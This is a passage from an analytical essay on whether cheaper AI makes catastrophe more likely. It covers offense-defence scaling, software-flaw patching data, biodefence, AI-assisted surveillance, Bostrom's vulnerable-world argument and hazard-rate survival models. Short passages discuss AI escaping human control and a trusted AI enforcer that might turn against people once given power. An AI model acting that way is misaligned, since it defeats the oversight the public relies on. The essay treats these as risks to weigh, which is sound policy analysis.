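The threat of punishment might reduce the number of attempted attacks on a power grid, better security software might make each attempt less likely to succeed, and spare equipment and repair plans would limit the damage. If these measures halved the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage from each success, expected harm would fall to one eighth. That would offset an eightfold increase in the number of people able to attack. Bernardi and colleagues offer such examples as illustrations and do not claim that any particular measure would work.

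This approach is attractive because many of the measures would also help against accidents, natural disasters and attackers who don't use AI. But it works only if the buffer is long enough. Toner accepts that it might fail if several new threats arrived together, if someone found a way to make released models suddenly much better at hacking, or if operators of critical infrastructure could not change their practices in time.

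She is also less hopeful about AI that escapes human control, because people have little experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues add that developers might not be able to trust such AI to defend them, and that if careful developers slow down to make their models safe, less careful ones can catch up.

### When more investment favours the defender

Better AI helps both sides find flaws in software, so one might expect the advantages to cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that they need not. Their model concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not:

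expected zero days = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws that the defender has missed

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some at random. If each finds 20, the attacker will have, on average, 16 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds 50, then falls to 16 if each finds 80 and to zero if each finds all 100. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and expect better automated tools to have the same effect.

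The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest and that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both sides used similar AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can concentrate forces on a weak point in a thinly held border, but this gets harder once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line. The pattern occurs if a defender can protect any point almost completely, has the resources to protect them all, and suffers little harm once every point is safe.

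Missile defence probably never reaches that stage. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, and each has a 70% chance of hitting. Then 9% of the missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, ten times as many missiles reach the ship. The defender could prevent this only by firing so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way.

Even when the model favours defence in the long run, defenders have to pay for it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that attackers gain if companies don't invest in cyberdefence. A bank may buy the newest tools while a small hospital keeps running old software, and attackers can choose the hospital.

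### Finding flaws and fixing them

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. This is close to what Toner recommends. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

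Repairs went much more slowly for open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Security researchers checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as severe as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

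The figure is low partly because it was reported early. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic expected many more fixes soon. It also thinks it missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic sells security tools, so it has a reason to emphasise how many flaws its models find.

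If the figures are roughly right, Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a gap, because it counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. Suppose both sides find all 100 flaws, but the defender has fixed only 14% of them when the attacker strikes. The attacker can then use 86 flaws, rather than zero as in the model. If the defender fixes fewer than half of the flaws it finds, better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at every level of investment, and the later stage that favours defence never arrives.

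Fixing flaws faster helps only if users also install the updates quickly. Once a fix is published, attackers can learn from it what the flaw was and target anyone who has not yet updated. GLM-5.3 produced its attacks on Firefox by working from published fixes.

AI may remove some of these delays. Companies used the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference in speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects depend on volunteers and careful disclosure. This suggests that money and organisation limit repair more than technical obstacles do, so governments could speed it up by paying for maintenance.

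Programmers also keep adding new flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies a similar problem for attacks on AI systems. If the list of possible attacks is finite and every repair lasts, defenders who keep testing eventually deal with all of them. If the list keeps growing, defenders may eventually deal with each attack but always have some left to fix. For ordinary software, the outcome depends on whether AI reduces programmers' rate of mistakes faster than it increases the amount of code they write.

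Premise 5 is not established for cyberattacks. Software owners can benefit from the same falling prices as attackers, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. But evidence from 2026 supports the premise in the short run, because AI has made flaws much cheaper to find but has not sped up every later step of defence as much.

### Detection, vaccines and protective equipment

Biological defence starts from a worse position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One reason, according to Pilz and colleagues, is that a very capable protein model may still not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

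Medicines also have to go through slow physical steps. Scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but Americans outside clinical trials did not get their first doses until December. Better AI would have saved little of that time unless it shortened the trials or the manufacturing.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later research, but their conditions suggest which defences are more promising. A vaccine usually works against one pathogen or a few related ones, so an attacker can choose another, and defenders would struggle to prepare a vaccine for every possibility. Good masks and clean indoor air work against most airborne germs regardless of their design, so an attacker gains less by using AI to alter a virus. Governments can also stockpile masks before they know what the threat will be.

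These defences don't have to be perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, measures that prevent just over two-thirds of infections will make an outbreak shrink. Early detection makes them more effective. When cases double every four days, starting two weeks earlier means facing about one-eleventh as many cases. But protective equipment helps little if people don't wear it, or if the disease spreads through food or attacks crops.

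Toner lists detection, stockpiles and vaccines that work against many pathogens as examples of what governments could prepare, though she says she is not an expert and that these are not the right recommendations. None of them requires a defender to have better AI than the attacker. But they take years to build, and a government that waits for the first attack will have wasted the buffer. Premise 5 therefore looks stronger in biology than in software, provided attackers overcome the lack of practical skill that still holds most of them back.

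### If one technology favours attackers

Good defences against most attacks would not save a settlement if one cheap technology let a single person do catastrophic damage that nobody could prevent. If AI makes ten dangerous technologies cheap, and each has an independent 95% chance of being defensible, the chance that all ten are is about 60%. Pilz and colleagues accept that both defence and oversight of computing may be inadequate if AI lets individuals do enormous harm.

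Some technologies may favour attackers. This is a good objection to relying on defence alone, but only if the technology also needs no laboratory, synthetic DNA or other input that governments can still control. The threat of retaliation can also prevent attacks. Missiles may favour the attacker at sea, yet states seldom fire them at each other's ships, because the victim would know who did it and could retaliate. That threat works much less well against an anonymous individual or a group that wants to destroy everyone, including itself.

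Governments could also restrict only the few AI abilities that nobody can defend against. Pilz and colleagues recommend preparing early for such restrictions, including bans on particular areas of research. A narrow ban would give up much less than a ban on all AI progress. However, Bernardi and colleagues note that removing knowledge of virology from a model might hinder a terrorist but would also hinder students and scientists who fight disease. And because the cost of building dangerous AI keeps falling, a narrow ban can only give people time to find a defence.

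The disagreement is partly about loss of control. As Fogelson and colleagues explain, if many well-behaved AI systems can restrain a bad one, safety depends mostly on the average system, and cheap AI may even make everyone safer. But if a single uncontrolled system can cause a catastrophe, the worst system matters most, and every new developer adds to the risk. Nobody has evidence that settles which is true for systems more capable than today's.

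### Cheaper monitoring and its cost to liberty

If defence fails, governments may want to monitor the people who could attack, and AI could make this much cheaper. Suppose ten million people each used a powerful model for 100,000 tokens a day. At $1 per million tokens, an AI monitor could read all of it for $365 million a year. If the price then fell 4.6-fold a year, the estimated rate for open-weight models, the same monitoring would cost under $4 million a year three years later. The monitor gets cheaper for the same reasons as the dangerous model, which is some reason to think policing need not become unaffordable.

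But an AI monitor can check only the data it receives. To check what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer, the government would need access to that computer, and cheaper AI does not provide that access. Inspectors of data centres could also use AI to check power records and camera footage, but only at sites they already knew about.

Toner compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, but that a government monitoring software on private computers has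 no comparable material to track.

Mistakes would also affect many innocent people. Suppose 100 of the ten million users planned an attack. A monitor that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce 99 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Police could investigate only the most suspicious cases, or let AI decide whom to restrict, which would leave people little chance to challenge a mistake.

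Some defences are intrusive even when they work. Pilz and colleagues note that protecting people from AI manipulation might require monitoring private messages, and that automated cyberdefence may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval. They want legal standards that protect privacy while still letting such systems work.

The expense of surveillance has also limited its abuse. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff to watch some 16 million people. A government with cheap AI could watch a population of that size with far fewer staff, and could use the same system against its critics. Checks at a few suppliers, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA, pose less of this danger because they don't require access to everyone's home or conversations.

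## Whether falling costs make permanent vigilance unavoidable

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that surveillance of everyone might one day be the only way to keep civilisation alive. The paper covers technology in general, but its central example is a dangerous ability that becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to acquire, which is what the five-premise argument predicts for AI.

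### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, instead of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and someone else would soon have had the same idea. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. The government could have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after people had destroyed a few cities.

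Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly today's, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

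Cheap weapons are only one of the vulnerabilities Nick Bostrom describes in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". In another, a few powerful states have strong reasons to strike first, which is closer to a state breaking out of an AI agreement. In his "easy nukes" example, a single discovery makes nuclear weapons easy to build, whereas AI costs fall over several years. Governments should therefore get more warning with AI, unless someone publishes or steals a dangerous model.

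Bostrom does not think the world could stop technological progress altogether, and he believes permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He thinks changing people's motives would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between one and ten thousand on a logarithmic scale. Halving the number of attackers prevents the disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, which has a probability of log 2 / log 10,000, or about 7.5%.

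Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing and global governance. In the extreme version of this policing, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to a human officer. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would have to force reluctant states to run such a system and prevent states from attacking each other. He warns that a government might have only days or hours to act after a dangerous discovery, so it would have to build all this in advance and perhaps keep it on standby.

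Bostrom accepts that such a system could help a despot, and that a bad world government might never let anyone replace it. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), objects that Bostrom looks for new arguments for governance but says almost nothing about the arguments against it. Hanson also compares the approach to changing the law because of an extreme case, which lawyers consider a bad idea. An equally extreme and unlikely story might support less government, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other.

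### A model of the yearly risk

A simple model helps to separate what falling costs imply from what these stories suggest. The hazard rate h is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet:

h = number of capable actors × yearly chance that each causes a catastrophe

chance of surviving to year T = e^(−H)

H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of h over all years up to T. With ten actors and a one in a thousand chance for each, as in the earlier example, h starts at 1%. Both inputs are invented, since nobody has measured them. The table shows what happens if h then changes in four different ways.

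| Hazard, starting from 1% a year | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | Less than one in a million | Practically zero | Zero |
| Doubles for 3 years, then stays at 8% | 52% | 0.04% | Zero |
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 37% | Zero |
| Falls 5% a year | 92% | 82% | 82% |

If the hazard doubles every year, H reaches 1 after about six years, and the chance of surviving that long is 37%. Stopping the growth after three years helps, but the average wait for a catastrophe from that point is still only 12.5 years. A control that stops dangerous AI from spreading further therefore achieves little if the hazard is already high.

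H stays finite only in the last case, where it never exceeds 0.2. A falling hazard is not always enough to keep H finite. Suppose the hazard falls to half its starting level after 20 years, a third after 40, a quarter after 60, and so on. H then grows without limit, so a catastrophe is certain in the end, although the chance of surviving a thousand years is still 46%. Lasting for ever is a very strict standard in any case. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters alone have up to a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. A settlement that kept the hazard at 0.01% a year would fail the strict standard but have a 99% chance of lasting a century.

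In the model, a settlement must also make each actor safer as costs fall. If the number of capable actors doubles every year, the hazard can fall by 5% a year only if each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe falls by more than half annually. After ten years, each actor would have to be about 1,700 times safer than at the start. The doubling cannot continue indefinitely, because ten actors who doubled every year would outnumber humanity within 30 years, but a settlement would have to survive until the doubling stopped.

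The model multiplies the risk per actor by the number of actors, which assumes that actors fail independently. They might not. If a thousand actors all used the same AI system, and it went wrong either everywhere or nowhere, together they would be no more dangerous than one. But if one careless laboratory prompted its rivals to cut corners, the hazard would be higher than the model's product. Differences between actors can matter even more than their number, since the care taken by nine actors hardly helps if a tenth acquires the technology in order to use it.

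Uncertainty about the hazard makes long-run survival more likely than the average hazard implies. Suppose the hazard is constant and equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year. The average is 1%, but the chance of surviving a century is 53%, compared with 37% if the hazard were known to be 1%, because there is an even chance that the world is fairly safe. A person who is quite worried about the next few decades can therefore still think civilisation has a reasonable chance of lasting much longer.

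### What published models assume

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses a version of the constant-hazard model to suggest why astronomers find no sign of other civilisations. He supposes that biotechnology usually destroys them before they spread to other planets. If E people, groups or states can each end civilisation, and each has a yearly chance P of doing so, then

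median lifetime ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

To estimate E, Sotos counted scientists with relevant skills. PubMed, an index of medical research, listed more than 1.5 million author names on papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers. If a future discovery gave each person in this group the ability to end civilisation, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year, the median lifetime would be about 39 years.

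Growth in the number of capable people shortens these lifetimes a great deal. If E grows at a continuous rate r, the median lifetime becomes

ln(1 + r × lifetime with constant E) / r

A median of 600 years falls to about 190 if E grows by 1% a year, and to less than nine if E doubles every year. So a society that looks safe for centuries could be in danger within a decade if the dangerous ability suddenly started to spread.

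Sotos's estimate of E is much weaker than his mathematics. He accepts that far fewer people than E counts actually engineer organisms, and the technology that would make the other authors he counts dangerous does not exist yet. He also assumes that an attack never fails once someone starts it. His estimates that human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts.

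Sotos also describes a 2013 model by Cooper in which ten billion people each have a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills half the population. About a thousand attacks would be expected in the first year, yet humanity lasts 8,000 years on average, likely because each attack also kills half the potential attackers. With the population growing at 2% a year, growth would offset the deaths from attacks once the population fell to roughly 300,000. Humanity can therefore survive for thousands of years after losing almost everyone, which would not be a successful settlement.

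Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more hopeful because in their model the risk of catastrophe changes with technology. If every level of technology carries some risk, freezing all progress makes a catastrophe certain eventually, because society faces that risk forever. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, which improves the chance of survival if later levels are safer. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain at any speed.

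To explain why later levels might be safer, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that society can give up consumption for safety:

consumption = A × x

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

The hazard is proportional to A^α x^β, where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people allow themselves, and β is larger than both α and 1. With α = 1 and β = 2, if technology becomes four times as productive and society cuts x from 1 to 0.4, the hazard falls by 36% and consumption still rises by 60%. Richer people get less out of extra consumption and have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they are willing to spend more on safety. The hazard may then rise at first and fall later, which economists call a Kuznets curve.

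Vigilance never ends in this model. Better technology always raises the hazard if society keeps forgoing the same share of what it could consume, so that share has to grow. Society becomes rich enough to do this without its consumption falling. This is probably the most attractive form permanent vigilance could take, but it requires a government that chooses the best policy for everyone.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), an early draft by Aschenbrenner, included the possibility that nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe if growth adds too much risk and safety research becomes less productive too quickly. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is usually above zero.

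These arguments for faster growth apply when all technologies advance together. Cheaper AI might instead give attackers new abilities several years before defenders can use them, in which case faster progress could increase the total risk. The model therefore doesn't imply that governments should let AI costs fall as quickly as possible.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the hazard will fall to a lasting low level. He points out that every country benefits from safety no matter who pays for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Thorstad's other main objection is that Aschenbrenner's draft made risk depend on consumption, although the worst risks seem to come from technology. The 2024 model avoids this objection by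 including technology directly, but it still assumes a single planner who weighs everyone's interests.

### Ways to keep the hazard falling

A high minimum cost for dangerous AI would limit the number of capable actors. Evidence on the minimum computing AI needs gives little reason to rely on such a limit, and even if it exists, it would only stop the hazard from growing. The ten actors in the model would still produce a hazard of 1% a year. Governments would have to watch those actors, and make them steadily safer, for as long as the technology existed. The scale of this permanent vigilance would be fixed and probably manageable, at least until an AI model leaked.

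Defence could lower the hazard even if everyone had the capability. Some defences, such as clean indoor air, need only ordinary maintenance once they are in place. A government that relied on them would have no reason to monitor what people do with their computers. Most software defences need continual repair, although AI could do much of that work.

But a technology that makes one attack harmless may leave others open. Sotos points out that if biology allowed a million different attacks and each took a year to counter, the world would be exposed for a million years. Suppose a new dangerous ability appears every ten years and leaves the world exposed to a 1% yearly hazard for two years. The average hazard is then 0.2% a year, and H grows without limit. If each period of exposure instead added 20% less to H than the one before, H would never exceed 0.1, and the chance of surviving for ever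 would be about 90%. Defence therefore has to get faster or more general over time, unless dangerous inventions eventually stop.

A trustworthy AI system could also enforce the rules. It would search for secret training runs, monitor dangerous equipment and perhaps intervene before a human could. Vigilance would continue, but it would be automated. The enforcer could improve along with the systems it watches, so governments would not need ever more inspectors. Bostrom's panopticon already uses AI for the first check, and a more capable system might need much less information about innocent people. Thorstad mentions the related idea of AI putting civilisation under one manager able to control all its risks, but sets it aside as too large a subject for his paper.

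Almost everything then depends on whether the enforcer is trustworthy. If there is a 10% chance that it turns against people as soon as they give it power, switching it on is as dangerous as about ten and a half years at a hazard of 1% a year. That risk could be worth taking if the hazard afterwards fell close to zero. If the chance is 50%, the equivalent is 69 years, and a government would do better to wait if it had any prospect of making the system safer.

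The people in charge of the enforcer could also abuse it. Suppose surveillance lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, but creates a 0.5% yearly chance of a tyranny that nobody can remove. If such a tyranny counts as a catastrophe, the total falls only to 0.6%. If the yearly chance of tyranny were above 0.9%, surveillance would increase the total risk. Bostrom suggests dividing control so that using the system requires permission from several independent bodies. This might lower the chance of abuse, but he leaves open whether it would work in practice.

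The hazard could also stay low because few people want the dangerous capability. The nuclear record shows that this is possible among states, but governments still had to stay vigilant by maintaining alliances and inspections. If one person could use a technology to destroy civilisation, demand would have to fall to zero, which is far less plausible.

Bostrom thinks screening the people who work in the relevant laboratories could help while only a few specialists can use a new technology. Governments could use the few years this gains to prepare other measures. But screening out malicious people does not prevent accidents, and many people want to build powerful AI.

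### Buying time, lasting security or endless management

Scher and colleagues at MIRI see controls on computing as a way to gain time for alignment research. They think humanity could probably survive the wars and terrorism that AI might make worse, but not a superintelligence with the wrong goals. The controls need to last only until the research is done, not forever.

How quickly controls weaken is therefore extremely important. Suppose a halt begins with a 1% yearly risk that someone evades it and causes a catastrophe. If the risk stays at 1%, a 30-year halt has a 74% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the risk doubles every five years because dangerous AI gets cheaper, the chance is 81% for a ten-year halt but only about 1% for a 30-year one. The case for a halt is thus much stronger if alignment takes ten years rather than thirty, unless the treaty also stops research into cheaper methods.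 Trammell and Aschenbrenner's warning about freezing technology has less force here, because MIRI wants to halt one technology temporarily while others advance.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a more complete success. He thinks humanity is in a dangerous period that it can leave behind by becoming more prudent, patient and united. In Thorstad's account, Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something equally final) by 2100 at one in six, or about 0.2% a year over 80 years. *open problems in the law of mad science* suggests that his goal of "existential security" would amount to ending the tendency for destruction to get easier.

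Thorstad replies that Ord gives few details of how this would happen. He considers the example of uniting all countries into one. A country with 5% of the world's people might neglect the other 95%, so uniting would make it care about at most 20 times as many people. That would be a large improvement, but Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor for a very long future to be likely. His objection is serious if the aim is to survive for millions of years, but cutting an annual risk of 0.2% by a factor of 20 would give a settlement a 99% chance of lasting a century.

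People who expect lasting security also have more reason to make large sacrifices now than people who expect the danger to continue indefinitely. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's existential risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century. If the risk never changes, the cut is worth a tenth of a century of human life. If the danger lasts only two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the same cut is worth 16 centuries.

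Others expect that AI's dangers will always need managing and do not regard this as a failure. Toner's proposal to prepare for each new ability before it spreads has no point at which governments could stop. Cities likewise maintain fire brigades and clean water supplies indefinitely, without expecting to eliminate fire or germs. The comparison is reassuring if a failure kills some people and the survivors can learn from it, but not if the first failure leaves nobody able to improve the system.

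This position also depends on the burden of management staying bearable. A fixed team of inspectors that gets better tools every year might cope with cheaper AI. But a policy that has to put more people under surveillance each year would eventually meet public resistance, and the government might abandon it or become oppressive. People who accept permanent vigilance can therefore still reject controls that keep tightening.

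Some people reject the premise that technology is making small groups more dangerous. Hanson says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global catastrophes, found no strong trend either. On a standard index of weapons' lethality, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear bomb are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

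In terms of the model, these critics think that almost no individual has any chance of causing a global catastrophe, so the number of people with a powerful tool does not matter. The historical record supports them, but it comes from a period when the most destructive weapons required either rare materials or a large organisation. AI could remove the need for an organisation before the change appears in any record of deaths. The falling cost of working attacks on software is close to the kind of data Hanson asks for, but nobody has yet shown that the damage one person can do is growing at a similar rate.
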